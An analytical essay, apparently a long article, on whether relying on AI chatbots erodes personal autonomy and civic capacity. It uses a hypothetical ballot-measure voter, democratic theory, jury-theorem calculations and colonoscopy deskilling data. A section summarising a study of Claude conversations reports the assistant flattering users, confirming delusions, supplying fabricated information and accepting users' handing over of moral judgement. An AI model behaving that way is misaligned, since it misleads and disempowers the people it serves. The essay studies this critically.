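Kant's physician is an awkward example for him, because it is often wise to let a doctor advise on diet. The philosopher John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) argues more generally that if I have good reasons to think an expert has good reasons for a claim, then I have good reasons to believe it, even if I could never follow the expert's reasons. Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig cites a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have produced the result alone. It is sometimes irrational to think for oneself, because a layperson who insisted on working everything out would end up with worse beliefs.

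Hardwig's argument defends the voter only if she has good reasons to trust her source. With a physician, those reasons include a licence and colleagues who may catch mistakes. With a chatbot, she might rely on its record with similar questions or on the documents it links to. If an answer has no warning signs, she can't tell whether it is right just from how it reads, so she has to check some of those documents. The argument also applies more readily to facts than to values. An engineer knows better than she does how long the water mains will last, but engineering can't settle whether pensioners should help pay for them.

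### Choosing to delegate, and who may object

People often delegate on purpose. Danaher has an accountant do his tax returns, and few would say this makes him less autonomous, since deciding what to hand over, and to whom, takes judgement. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) likewise separated how much work an AI agent should do from who should have authority over consequential decisions. They also valued doing some activities for the experience itself.

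However, *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) cautions that approving the final product doesn't guarantee control. The voter can read the finished letter and send it freely. If she had her reasons before she asked, the chatbot acted as a secretary. Danaher defends automated affectionate messages on similar grounds, provided they convey what the sender really feels. If the voter first saw the reasons in the draft, she can still make them her own by testing them as she would test a stranger's letter, but without that test she has decided only whether to sign.

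Suppose she would rather not think about water mains. Preventing her, for her own good, from delegating the question would be paternalism. In *On Liberty*, Mill argues that a competent adult's own good does not justify forcing him. An official who tried to preserve voters' reasoning skills by banning them from using chatbots would resemble one of Kant's guardians.

This is a strong objection to banning adults from using AI, but it doesn't show that their choice is wise or that nobody may criticise it. It also has little force in a classroom. Mill excluded children from his principle and accepted that young people need teaching and training, so a teacher who requires an essay without AI is not overriding an adult's choice. Voting is less clear, because the voter's decision also affects her neighbours' taxes and water.

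### People whom AI frees

Kant's charge of laziness is least fair to people for whom unaided work is hardest. Danaher cites scarcity research against Carr, including a study that linked a shortage of money to weaker self-control and to reasoning deficits of up to 15 IQ points. An assistant might relieve some of that burden, but this is only a hope, and the research behind it is uncertain. Camerer and colleagues failed to replicate a scarcity experiment by Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir.

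Disability is a clearer case. Boyd's *Offloading Ourselves* recounts the experience of Hannah Alice Simon, a blind student at the University of Notre Dame who wrote in her student newspaper against the claim that AI erodes human dignity. With delivery robots, she no longer depended on friends or strangers for every meal. ChatGPT gave her practice problems and solutions in a format her screen reader could handle, which helped her succeed in required mathematics and science courses. An app describes aloud what her phone's camera shows.

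AI gave Simon more options, and the practice problems made her more competent, so she gained autonomy on almost any account of it. Boyd worries that a society might come to prize self-reliance so highly that it values helping people less, but that concern about society gives Simon little reason to give up her tools. Her case does little to defend asking a chatbot how to vote, though, because she doesn't hand over a judgement about what matters in any of these examples.

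The writer Meghan O'Rourke, whose story Boyd also tells, began with a similar gain. She has a chronic illness that affects her thinking and energy, and she found that ChatGPT "didn't diminish my sense of agency; it restored it". It seemed like an intern at first, but she came to rely on it for more of her professional and personal work, uploaded her books and wrote prompts that helped it mimic her style. Its sharp versions of what she was trying to say first thrilled her, then confused her, and she felt "as if I were somehow now derivative". In the end she compared it to a ghost that had colonised her brain and was controlling her fingers as she typed.

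O'Rourke went from handing over the burdens around her writing to handing over part of the writing itself. In Frankfurt's terms, she endorsed the arrangement at first and later had second thoughts, so an early favourable judgement may need revisiting. Simon's and O'Rourke's personal accounts show that both outcomes are possible, but two cases aren't enough to judge how common either is.

### How often users hand over their judgement

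In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tried to measure part of the problem. The researchers, from the AI company Anthropic, ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto, analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements don't reflect her values, or her actions don't fit her values.

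In one of their examples, which is close to Measure C, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, or push her towards the view that economic needs come first. Or she might ask it to draft a public comment that turns out not to express her position. On this definition, deference and deskilling count as disempowering only if they lead to results like these. Even if the comment misrepresents her, she may still be able to write a good one herself.

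Conversations seldom reveal people's real values, so the researchers measured the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Anthropic gives these rates in its summary of the study:

| What might be distorted | What counts as mild | What counts as severe | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
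| Beliefs | Claude flatters the user or lets a minor factual error pass | Claude confirms delusions or provides fabricated information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user occasionally asks Claude's opinion on values but keeps authority | The user systematically hands over moral judgement | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user seeks input, often on minor decisions, but keeps authority | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

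The mild category includes much ordinary advice, such as whether to send a message now. The voter who asks once how to vote on Measure C would probably fall into it, and few people would say she had lost her autonomy. Severe cases are rare, but Sharma and colleagues estimate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them each day would have severe potential to distort beliefs.

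The rate varied widely by subject. Roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with about 5% on society and culture and less than 1% on software development. Anthropic's chart shows about 3% for legal and government topics. The researchers didn't report ballot questions separately, so none of these figures is a rate for voters.

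Users usually asked Claude what to do or whether they were in the wrong, and they mostly accepted the answer. Anthropic concludes that people gave up their judgement voluntarily and that Claude obliged, which is closer to Kant's complaint than to manipulation. But many of these users can't fairly be called lazy. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, and the risk of disempowerment rose with vulnerability.

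Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more approval than average. Ratings fell below average when the user seemed to have taken on a distorted value judgement or acted on the AI's advice against her own values. Some people regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me". But users who had adopted false beliefs and appeared to act on them still rated the conversations favourably. This limits Danaher's advice to trust our own sense of whether a choice has made us happy, because someone may be right that she is happy with a decision and not know that it rests on a falsehood.

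The study covers one company's chatbot and examines each conversation separately, so it can't show whether someone later regretted a decision or gradually stopped thinking for herself. The researchers therefore expect to have missed some harm. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether a worried person would have got equally bad advice from a friend. The model's ratings fell within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so this is a lenient test. Among conversations that users rated, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, and the researchers can't tell whether Claude, its users or the people who leave ratings had changed.

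### Questions to put to a real case

A teacher, official or user can put the following questions to each thing a person hands over:

1. Can she give the reasons in her own words and answer an obvious objection?
2. Did she decide what to delegate, and for a reason she can state?
3. How would she find out what the AI left out or got wrong?
4. Who gains if she follows its advice?
5. Would she still approve if she looked back on how she reached the decision?

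The summary of Measure C is probably weakest on the question about omissions. The voter can address this by checking a few claims against the legal text, starting with those that would change her vote. When the chatbot weighs the two sides, she also needs to ask which considerations are missing and whom they would help. She is still making the judgement if she has named what matters to her, as Adam Johnson did.

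The recommendation needs more care. She might follow it because the chatbot was reliable when she checked it on local questions, and because she has told it what she values. Those are reasons to defer, like a union member's reasons for following the union's guide. If she asks only because she always does, she is close to the automatic deference that concerns Danaher. Her satisfaction with the answer is weak evidence either way.

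The letter is the most doubtful of her requests, because it presents reasons to the public as hers. If the chatbot supplied them, the neighbour's question about tenants will probably reveal that. She doesn't have to start again from the eleven pages, though. She could pick out the reasons that convince her, look for the best reply to each, and rewrite the letter around those that still convince her.

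## Ask what democracy needs citizens to be able to do

The Measure C voter might govern her own judgement well and still lack an ability her town needs her to have. Whether handing her thinking over to AI damages civic capacity depends on what a democracy requires of its citizens, and political theorists disagree about that. Some want citizens who can argue in public, object to decisions and take a turn in office. Others want citizens only to choose sensibly between the options.

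In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill judged governments both by how well they manage public affairs with the abilities people already have and by whether they improve those abilities or let them decline. A chatbot might do well on the first count and badly on the second, by helping the town decide Measure C correctly this year but leaving voters less able to decide the next measure without it.

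### Learning by taking part

Mill imagines a wise, kind and extremely capable despot who does all the thinking about public affairs. He expects such a ruler to produce a "mentally passive people", because few people bother to think when their thinking will have no effect. He considers a good despot more harmful than a bad one in a developed country, because people under mild rule lose the energy they would need to resist the next ruler.

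Mill thought public duties had the opposite effect. An English shopkeeper who serves on a jury or in a parish office has to weigh interests other than his own, and he does it alongside people who have more practice and can explain their reasons. His evidence is thin by modern standards. He points to the quality of the speeches that Athenian orators thought would sway ordinary citizens, and asserts that jurors have a wider range of ideas than men who have only sold goods over a counter.

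Mill's explanation applies to anyone who sees no point in thinking. The voter may reach that state if she believes the chatbot will always weigh a measure better than she can, even though, unlike a despot's subject, she can ignore the chatbot and her vote still counts. She may also lose practice at considering other people. If she asks only what Measure C will do to her own household, she never has to hear from a tenant or a pensioner.

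The American philosopher John Dewey also saw democracy as an education. In *Democracy and Education* (1916) he described it as more than a form of government: it was a way of living together and sharing experience. But he didn't expect every citizen to investigate every question. In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927) he argued that citizens need to be able to judge how knowledge supplied by others bears on their common concerns, and that this depends on better debate and discussion. Using a chatbot's summary of Measure C is consistent with this view. Dewey would have had more reason to object if voters read their summaries at home and stopped going to the town meeting.

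### Giving reasons to one another

Other theorists emphasize citizens' ability to justify their votes to the people who must live with the result. The American philosopher John Rawls held that we owe one another reasons that others could reasonably accept, whatever their religion or outlook. He limited this duty to constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice, so it probably doesn't cover decisions about water mains. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas applied the duty to give reasons more widely. In his account, anyone who makes a claim implicitly undertakes to back it with reasons if challenged, and open debate of this kind gives laws their legitimacy.

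The voter would then need to turn "my taxes will go up" into a reason a stranger could share, such as the burden on anyone with a fixed income. A chatbot is good at this, and its help might bring a shy or inexperienced writer into a debate she would otherwise have avoided. But if she and her opponents all sign letters they can't defend, the newspaper could print a well-argued debate in which none of the writers could be persuaded.

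### Objecting to power

The philosopher Philip Pettit has a different idea of freedom, in which people are unfree if someone else has unchecked power to interfere in their lives, even if that person is kind and never uses that power. Mill came close to this when he wrote that the subjects of an easy-going despot are still "legally slaves, though of a prudent or indulgent master". Citizens therefore need to be able to contest decisions. They have to notice that a decision harms them, find out who made it and under what authority, and get others to join their objection. By the same reasoning, if a town can understand its budget only with one company's chatbot, that company has power over the town, however fairly it behaves.

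An opinion essay from ZNetwork argues that discontent comes from the gap between someone's own experience and the conditions she lives in, and that people who let chatbots put their discontent into words may gradually stop feeling it. The essay offers no evidence that this happens, and a tenant who is angry about her water bill could also use a chatbot to find the responsible official and the deadline for objections. But she has to notice the problem and get angry about it herself. Dewey similarly argued that the person wearing the shoe knows best where it pinches, even if the shoemaker knows best how to mend it.

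Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery and became a leading abolitionist, had good reason to care about the skills needed to object. In his 1845 autobiography he recalls that his master's wife began teaching him to read, until her husband forbade it, saying that learning would make Douglass unfit to be a slave. Douglass kept learning from white boys he met in the street, then studied a schoolbook of speeches that included a dialogue in which an enslaved man argues his master into freeing him. In 1894 he spoke at the founding of a school in Manassas for the descendants of freed slaves. Boyd quotes him as saying there that to deny people education is to deny them "the means of freedom".

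Boyd contrasts Douglass with Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who expects people without AI glasses to be at a cognitive disadvantage against their competitors. Boyd reads Douglass as valuing knowledge for its own sake, which seems only half right, since Douglass also valued reading for what it let him do. His story gives a good reason to keep some skills in one's own head, because whoever supplies the help can withdraw it, and may do so just when the learner becomes troublesome. The story also supports giving people access to AI. Douglass's master was trying to prevent the kind of teaching that a patient AI tutor could give anyone, and an official who keeps AI away from people with poor schools may be withholding education from them.

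### Control over one's own beliefs

These theories require different things of citizens, but the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Democracy, epistemic agency, and AI*, thinks they all depend on epistemic agency, meaning control over how one's political beliefs form and change. He distinguishes "thin" conceptions of democracy, in which citizens mainly vote, from "thick" ones, in which they also deliberate and take part directly. Both need epistemic agency, because even a vote expresses somebody else's judgement if the voter has been brainwashed.

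That paper is mostly about social media, targeted advertising and deepfakes (fabricated videos of real people). Coeckelbergh argues that convincing fakes spread false beliefs and may also lead people who can no longer trust their eyes to stop trusting their own ability to tell true from false. Recommendation systems also make people less likely to see evidence against what they believe.

Coeckelbergh (2025), in *LLMs, Truth, and Democracy*, extends the argument to chatbots. He grants that a search engine or a badly informed friend can also mislead people, but he worries that chatbots produce fluent text that appears true and so gives readers little encouragement to check it or think again. He also fears that answers built from old texts will trap people in the past. The voter's chatbot might describe the 1994 cap in detail but miss the main that burst last week, unless it searches current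 news. Coeckelbergh argues that these problems could occur but doesn't measure how often they do. His arguments also apply less to a voter who uses the chatbot to find the best case against her own view.

### Theories that ask less of each citizen

Coeckelbergh places the economist Joseph Schumpeter at the undemanding end. Schumpeter saw democracy as a method of choosing leaders, in which citizens had only to select which elite would govern. The American journalist Walter Lippmann reached a similar position by considering how little anyone can know. In *Public Opinion* (1922), he argued that people respond to the pictures in their heads because the real world is too large and complicated to know directly. In *The Phantom Public* (1925), he wrote that he had never met anyone, president or professor, who came close to the ideal of a citizen competent in all public affairs. He wanted the public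 to step in only when the people directly involved could not settle a dispute, and then to judge by outward signs, such as which side was resisting open inquiry.

Dewey accepted much of Lippmann's diagnosis but concluded that democracies should improve public discussion instead of expecting less from it. On Lippmann's view, the voter deciding on Measure C doesn't need to evaluate the engineering herself if she notices that one campaign refuses to publish its figures. Dewey would also want her to be able to discuss what the engineers' findings mean for the town.

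In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), Anthony Downs argued that most voters have good reason to stay poorly informed. Suppose a voter would be $500 worse off if the wrong side won, and her vote has a one in a thousand chance of deciding the result. Knowing which side is right is then worth at most 50 cents to her, which hardly justifies an evening spent reading legal text. Downs expected sensible people to let parties and interest groups collect and sift political information for them.

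AI changes this calculation by reducing the time it takes to get informed. If a decent summary takes two minutes, the voter may reasonably learn more about Measure C than she would have without a chatbot. But by the same calculation, she has no reason to spend twenty minutes checking the summary. That changes if she cares about the other households in town, because the stakes are then thousands of times larger.

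The political scientist Arthur Lupia tested how well voters can do when they rely on information from others. In 1988, Californians faced five rival ballot initiatives on insurance, in a campaign that cost more than $80 million. Ballot measures are a hard test partly because voters have little track record to judge them by (Lupia 2004, lecture slides). The Los Angeles Times article *Nader's Proposal Is Sole Insurance Plan Favored* reported that a poll that October found voters clearly confused by the competing measures.

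In *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, Lupia (1994) surveyed people who had faced this ballot and found that knowing the insurance industry's position very nearly made up for knowing little about the measures. Poorly informed voters who knew the industry's position came within three percentage points of well-informed voters on all five measures, while those who did not know it were between 8 and 49 points away.

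The survey somewhat overstated how well the shortcut worked. Its scoring gave people credit for leaving wrong answers blank, so some guessers counted as well informed. Correcting this widens the gap for voters who knew the industry's position to between 3 and 8 points, still much smaller than the gap for those who did not. The questions also tested whether voters knew which measure contained which provision, so a "well-informed" voter need not have known what the measures would do to insurance prices. Lupia later defended the general conclusion in a newspaper article about California's voters, *Are the State's Voters Up to the Task?*, writing that "Wonks aren't needed", only people who can find shortcuts that match their own outlook.

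Each theory gives the Measure C voter a different reason for care over what she hands to the chatbot:

| What democracy needs | What she must be able to do | Where the chatbot puts it most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by taking part (Mill, Dewey) | Consider other people's interests and discuss what expert findings mean for the town | The recommendation, if it replaces the discussion |
| Public justification (Rawls, Habermas) | Give reasons others could accept, and answer or accept objections | The letter |
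| Contesting power (Pettit, Douglass) | Notice a harm, trace who decided it and organise an objection | The summary, if it leaves out who gains and who decides |
| Judging from outside (Lippmann) | Tell which side is avoiding scrutiny | The weighing, if it treats an evasive campaign and an open one alike |
| Voting by cues (Downs, Lupia) | Find an endorsement and know whose interests lie behind it | The recommendation, if she cannot tell whose interests it serves |

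### Whether an assistant is one more cue

Lupia's finding that voters can vote well by knowing what insurers want may not extend to knowing what a chatbot recommends. The insurance industry was neither neutral nor especially trusted, but its position helped because voters knew what it wanted and could vote the other way. A biased source can therefore be a useful cue if people know the direction of its bias. A voter doesn't know which way her chatbot leans, if it leans at all, so she can't correct for it. An industry's endorsement is also public, so its opponents can attack it, but nobody else sees what the chatbot told her.

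In *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998), Lupia and Mathew McCubbins explain when people have reason to believe a stranger. The speaker should know the subject and share the listener's interests. If the listener can't judge the speaker's interests, outside pressures can make up for that, such as the likelihood that someone will check the statement, a penalty for lying, or visible effort or expense by the speaker. Jurors believe witnesses they have never met partly because witnesses face cross-examination and can be prosecuted for perjury.

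A chatbot does reasonably well on checking if it links to the legal text and the voter opens the link. It does worse on penalties, because a company might lose customers or face a lawsuit over bad answers, but seldom over one that a single voter saw in private. Effort provides no information, because the chatbot can argue either side of Measure C in seconds. A neighbour who spends her Saturdays delivering leaflets at least shows that she cares about the result.

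The voter can avoid much of this problem by using the chatbot to find cues instead of treating it as a cue. She could ask it who is paying for each campaign and where the tenants' association stands, then confirm the names in public records. She still has to know what those groups want, the skill Lupia's argument depends on.

This division of cognitive labour is the kind of reliance on others that Hardwig defended, and it lets a town decide well even if hardly anyone has read all eleven pages. But it works only if the engineer, the reporter and the tenants' association have looked at the question separately. If they all asked the same chatbot, their agreement would be much weaker evidence for the voter than it appears.

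### What copying does to a majority

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published a theorem in 1785 that makes this concern precise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), it applies when a group chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct whatever the group decides. If every voter has the same probability p of being right, p is more than one half, and voters' errors are independent, then the majority's chance of being right increases as the group grows, approaching certainty.

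Whether pensioners ought to help pay for the pipes may have no correct answer in this sense. But suppose Measure C depends on whether replacing the mains now will cost the town less over thirty years than repairing them as they burst. If 1,001 people vote, each with a 55% chance of being right, about 551 of them vote correctly on average, and that number typically varies by about 16 (one standard deviation). The majority is wrong only if fewer than 501 people vote correctly, so it is right about 99.9% of the time.

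Now let a share s of the voters copy one assistant. When the assistant is wrong, all of them are wrong, and the only correct votes come from the others, who make up (1 − s)p of the electorate on average. The majority will usually err once that falls below one half:

(1 − s)p < 1/2, which means s > 1 − 1/(2p).

At p = 0.55 the limit is about 9.1%. If 91 of the 1,001 voters copy the assistant, 910 remain, and 55% of 910 is 500.5, exactly half the electorate. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) gives the same limit in a form that also covers ballots with several options and voters of unequal ability. It also expresses the limit as a correlation between votes. If the assistant is no more accurate than the voters, a correlation of only about 0.008 between any two votes is enough to remove the theorem's guarantee.

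The limit seems low because the right answer has only a small lead among the independent voters. If each were right 70% of the time, nearly 29% of the electorate would have to copy a mistaken assistant for the wrong answer to win.

Suppose the assistant is right 80% of the time, far better than any single voter. With the other voters still at 55%, the results are:

| Voters who copy it | Average voter is right | Majority is right when the assistant is wrong | Majority is right overall |
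|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 50 (5%) | 56.2% | 93% | 98.6% |
| 100 (10%) | 57.5% | 37% | 87% |
| 200 (20%) | 60.0% | almost never | 80% |

Each person who copies the assistant becomes more likely to be right, but the town's decisions get worse. Beyond the limit, the electorate mostly repeats the assistant's answer, and adding voters doesn't help. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) makes the same point about any source that many voters follow. The test is therefore whether the assistant is right more often than the majority, which is much harder than being right more often than the typical voter.

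Nobody knows how large s is. Pew found that 8% of US adults used chatbots for information about the 2026 elections. That figure looks close to the limit, but it isn't an estimate of s, because it covers every chatbot and includes people who only looked up a candidate's position.

Copying is also much older than AI, and it does less damage when the sources disagree. Suppose 300 of the 1,001 voters follow one party's guide and 300 follow its rival's, and the two guides always give opposite answers. Those 600 votes cancel out, and the remaining 401 voters still give a correct majority about 98% of the time. *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025) notes that some kinds of negative correlation between voters can even strengthen Condorcet's result. If all 600 followed a single chatbot instead, its answer would always win, because 600 votes are a majority.

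### What would reverse the result

Copying the assistant does help, however, if voters are worse than chance. If each voter has a 45% chance of being right, a majority of 1,001 independent voters is right less than once in a thousand votes. Having 200 of them copy the assistant, which is right 80% of the time, raises that to about 80%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that people may judge well over a wide range of questions and still be wrong more often than right when the evidence they share is misleading, as when a lying witness seems honest. Suppose voters are right 55% of the time on three ballot questions out of four, and 45% of the time on the fourth because a campaign has misled them. Majorities of independent voters would then be right only about 75% of the time, and copying the assistant would improve on that.

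How often that happens is disputed. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) argues that the theorem's conditions are very unlikely to hold unless more competent voters' ballots carry more weight. Mill favoured extra votes for the educated, but few democrats today would accept this. A defender of AI can reasonably say that the 99.9% figure was never realistic for an election, and that a good assistant might do better than real electorates.

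Using several independent assistants would also help. Suppose the 200 copiers divide equally among five assistants, each right 80% of the time, whose mistakes are unrelated. The majority is then right about 99% of the time, because it is usually still right even if three of the five assistants are wrong.

AI systems tend to make the same mistakes. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) uses correlations measured between openly downloadable models from different families. If each model is 80% accurate, even an unlimited number of them voting together would be wrong roughly 4% to 18% of the time, compared with 20% for a single model. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates someone who consults 14 advisers, each 70% accurate. If their errors were independent, all 14 would be wrong together,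 and so appear to agree perfectly, about once in twenty million questions. With a correlation of 0.2 this happens about once in 2,000 questions, and with 0.5 about once in 66. These advisers are simulated, so the exact rates may not apply to real chatbots, but they show why a voter who gets the same answer from three chatbots should be only somewhat reassured.

The most attractive reversal comes from an assistant that improves people's own judgement. If 101 people vote at a town meeting and each is independently right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If practice with an assistant raises each person's accuracy to 60% and their mistakes remain independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. The town would also be harder to mislead, because nearly 17% of voters would have to copy the same wrong answer to outvote the rest, up from 9%.

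This gain depends on voters making their mistakes independently. The voter may reason carefully and copy nothing, but if her chatbot's summary leaves out the clause on tenants and her neighbours have read the same summary, they will all be missing the same information. A chatbot that sends one of them to the legal text, another to the engineers' report and a third to the people who rent on her street would make them better informed without leading them all to the same mistake.

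## Decide which skills must be kept, and by whom

Practice takes time, so the Measure C voter can't keep up every skill that might make her a better citizen, and her town can't reasonably ask her to. She needs a way to identify the core skills. Philosophers have proposed several tests for this, which give the same result for leaving laundry to a washing machine but different results for leaving a pupil's first essay to AI.

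### Tasks that matter for their own sake

Danaher thinks it is probably best to avoid AI help when the task is valuable in itself, the loss of ability is likely to be widespread, and the practical benefits are slight. In other cases, he thinks people can exaggerate the harm of losing a skill.

Danaher judges how widely losing a skill would affect a person by how much of their life the task takes up and whether they may one day have to manage without help. Tracking his spending is a small part of his life, and nobody pays him for it or relies on his guidance, so he is happy to leave it to his bank's software. He wants to keep reading and criticising philosophy himself. He sees little need to practise for all the software failing, because total disconnection is now rare.

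Few uses of AI fall under the rule, because all three conditions have to hold. A pupil who has a chatbot write her essay may get a good mark, which is more than a slight benefit to her, and she may find writing essays tedious. Danaher's rule then gives her no reason to write it herself. But a mark is useful mainly because other people take it as evidence that she can write, so it seems a mistake to count it as a benefit of not writing.

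The rule isn't much help to a councillor either, because Danaher excluded government uses of AI and questions of democratic participation. It works best for an adult's private chores and hobbies, where she can say for herself what she finds rewarding.

### Harmless losses and skills to hold in reserve

Appiah sorts skill losses by how much harm they do, and he considers most of them harmless in the long run. Some skills disappear along with the equipment, as Morse code did when the telegraph lines closed. Others were drudgery or excluded people from jobs. The sociologist Richard Sennett studied a Boston bakery where, in the 1970s, Greek men judged the bread by sight and smell. By the 1990s, computerised controls had replaced those skills. The old work had burned the men's arms and strained their backs. A more varied group of men and women could do the new work, though for lower pay.

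Appiah calls a steady loss through over-reliance "erosive" when it brings no compensating gain. People can lose abilities they seldom need but must have when something goes wrong. An airline pilot who has watched the autopilot for thousands of hours may freeze when it fails. Appiah describes these as losses of basic capacities, but flying by hand is a learned skill, and the evidence of fading with disuse is about skills.

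Often only some people need a reserve skill. The US Naval Academy brought back basic training in navigation by the stars because it feared that an enemy might jam GPS. Most sailors will never use a sextant at sea, but a few who know how might be enough to guide a fleet. Those people have to be where the skill is needed, though. A navigator ashore can't help a ship, and a pilot has to be able to fly the plane she is in. If a town's software fails on the night of the budget vote, somebody at that meeting has to be able to read the accounts.

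Appiah worries most about "constitutive" deskilling, the loss of capacities such as judgement, imagination and empathy, which people use every day and which make them who they are. He expects shallower conversation, less patience with ambiguity and more stock phrases rather than spectacular failures. A few specialists can't preserve these capacities for everyone else, because nobody can use another person's empathy. The weakness of the idea is that Appiah doesn't measure such a loss, and a test of people's sense of proportion when they aren't using AI would be very hard to design.

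### Ordinary skills and human capacities

Ferdman (2025), in *AI deskilling is a structural problem*, draws a similar line. She argues that people may lose ordinary skills such as basket-weaving or coding without harm, but should not lose the core human capacities to know, to create, to form meaningful relationships and to use their willpower, because exercising these well is part of living a good life. She borrows an example from the philosopher Thomas Hurka, in which standing on the summit of Mount Everest is valuable because of the climb, so getting there by helicopter doesn't have the same value.

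The skills that must be kept are harder to identify than the examples suggest, because people exercise the capacity to reason only through particular skills, such as coding, budgeting or arguing. They can give up any one of these, but giving up all of them leaves no occasion to reason. Ferdman similarly argues that a washing machine frees people from drudgery, but automating writing, searching, planning and decision-making together might leave them few chances to develop their capacities. A person deciding whether to give up a skill can therefore ask what else in her life will exercise the same capacity. A voter who lets a chatbot write her letters but argues every month at the tenants' association probably has little to worry about.

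Ferdman also objects to treating deskilling as a failure of individual willpower, because people would then have to be "virtuous superheroes". People learn a skill through long practice with others who have it and value it. A pupil whose friends and teachers see no value in essays is unlikely to write good ones, however determined she is. Ferdman calls surroundings "capacity-hostile" if they offer few occasions to practise and discourage people from looking for them elsewhere. Her main example is an AI assistant that organises someone's day, and eventually her life, until she follows its plans instead of making her own.

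She accepts that such an assistant doesn't harm people who use their capacities in other activities. Her argument is philosophical, so it can't show how many users do that. But it does imply that whoever designs the classroom or the app bears more responsibility than a sixteen-year-old user.

*The fundamental skills approach to deskilling*, a 2026 conference paper, bases its list on autonomy. It names three classes of skill that people should not lose to AI:

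1. general capacities for making informed decisions over a lifetime;
2. skills for reaching and maintaining democratic decisions in a community;
3. capacities that AI can't simulate in the first place, such as moral thinking and decisions based on values.

On this view a pocket calculator is harmless, but something is wrong with asking a language model whom to date or using one to write a first academic essay.

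The paper gives four arguments, which seem to me to support different lists of skills. One is that an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy, could disable electronics over a wide area. That is a reason for some people to keep skills in reserve, but it supports first aid and growing food at least as well as essay-writing. Another is the right to an open future, the idea that adults should not close off choices a child may want to make later. Because it protects children, it justifies a school curriculum but not a test for adults. The arguments from unhealthy dependence and the value of autonomy apply to adults too, but people depend on doctors and accountants without becoming less autonomous, so someone still has to decide when dependence is unhealthy.

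### Working out whether a lost skill matters: colonoscopy

Colonoscopy is one medical case with figures for both the loss and the gain. The doctor examines the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and removes them. Doctors measure their performance by the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. AI software can now mark suspicious spots on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI software for colonoscopies in late 2021. The date of an examination determined whether the software was used, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations (226 of 795) in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without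 it (145 of 648) in the three months afterwards. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Appiah thinks the benefits outweigh this loss. Pooled trials show that AI raises detection by about a fifth, so he argues that doctors would be irresponsible to refuse it out of pride. Whether he is right depends partly on how often they have the software. Let b be the detection rate before AI, u the unaided rate afterwards, a the rate with AI, and f the share of examinations in which AI is available. The clinic finds adenomas in more patients than before if

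f × a + (1 − f) × u > b, which means f > (b − u)/(a − u).

If AI raises the original rate by a fifth, a is 34.1% and the break-even is 6.0/11.7, or about 51%, so the software has to be available for just over half of examinations.

The answer depends heavily on *a*. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites 44 pooled trials with average detection rates of 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without, which is the gain of about a fifth. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* combines 48 trials and puts the gain at 26% for the product that the Polish clinics used. The gain may be smaller in ordinary practice. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports on a study of 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' facilities. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% where AI was introduced,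 a gain of about 8%, and fell slightly elsewhere. In the Polish study, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations (186 of 734), a lower rate than before AI was introduced.

| Assumed rate with AI | a | AI must be available for more than |
|---|---|---|
| 26% above the old rate (trials of the same product) | 35.8% | 45% of examinations |
| 20% above the old rate (pooled trials) | 34.1% | 51% |
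| 8% above the old rate (US veterans' facilities) | 30.8% | 72% |
| 20% above the reduced unaided rate | 26.9% | Never pays |
| The Polish doctors' own rate with AI | 25.3% | Never pays |

In the last two rows, a is below b, so even constant access to AI wouldn't restore the old rate. The row that starts from the reduced unaided rate reflects Budzyń and colleagues' suspicion that doctors in the trials had already lost some skill through using AI, which would have lowered their unaided results and made the gain from AI look too large. Zhou replies that nobody can tell without checking whether the doctors in each trial had used AI before. The row for the veterans' facilities probably makes AI look worse than it is, because it compares the same places before and after AI was introduced, and the later figure should already include any skill that doctors lost.

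The Polish clinics switched the software on and off for a trial, but a clinic that bought it would normally leave it on. With f close to 100%, the unaided rate hardly matters and the question is whether a is higher than b. The unaided rate matters again during a breakdown, or when a doctor moves to a hospital without the software. A breakdown also affects everyone at once, which an average doesn't show. Pilots have a much stronger reason than these doctors to stay able to work unaided, because many patients could wait a week for a colonoscopy but passengers can't wait for the autopilot to be repaired.

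### How far to trust the Polish result

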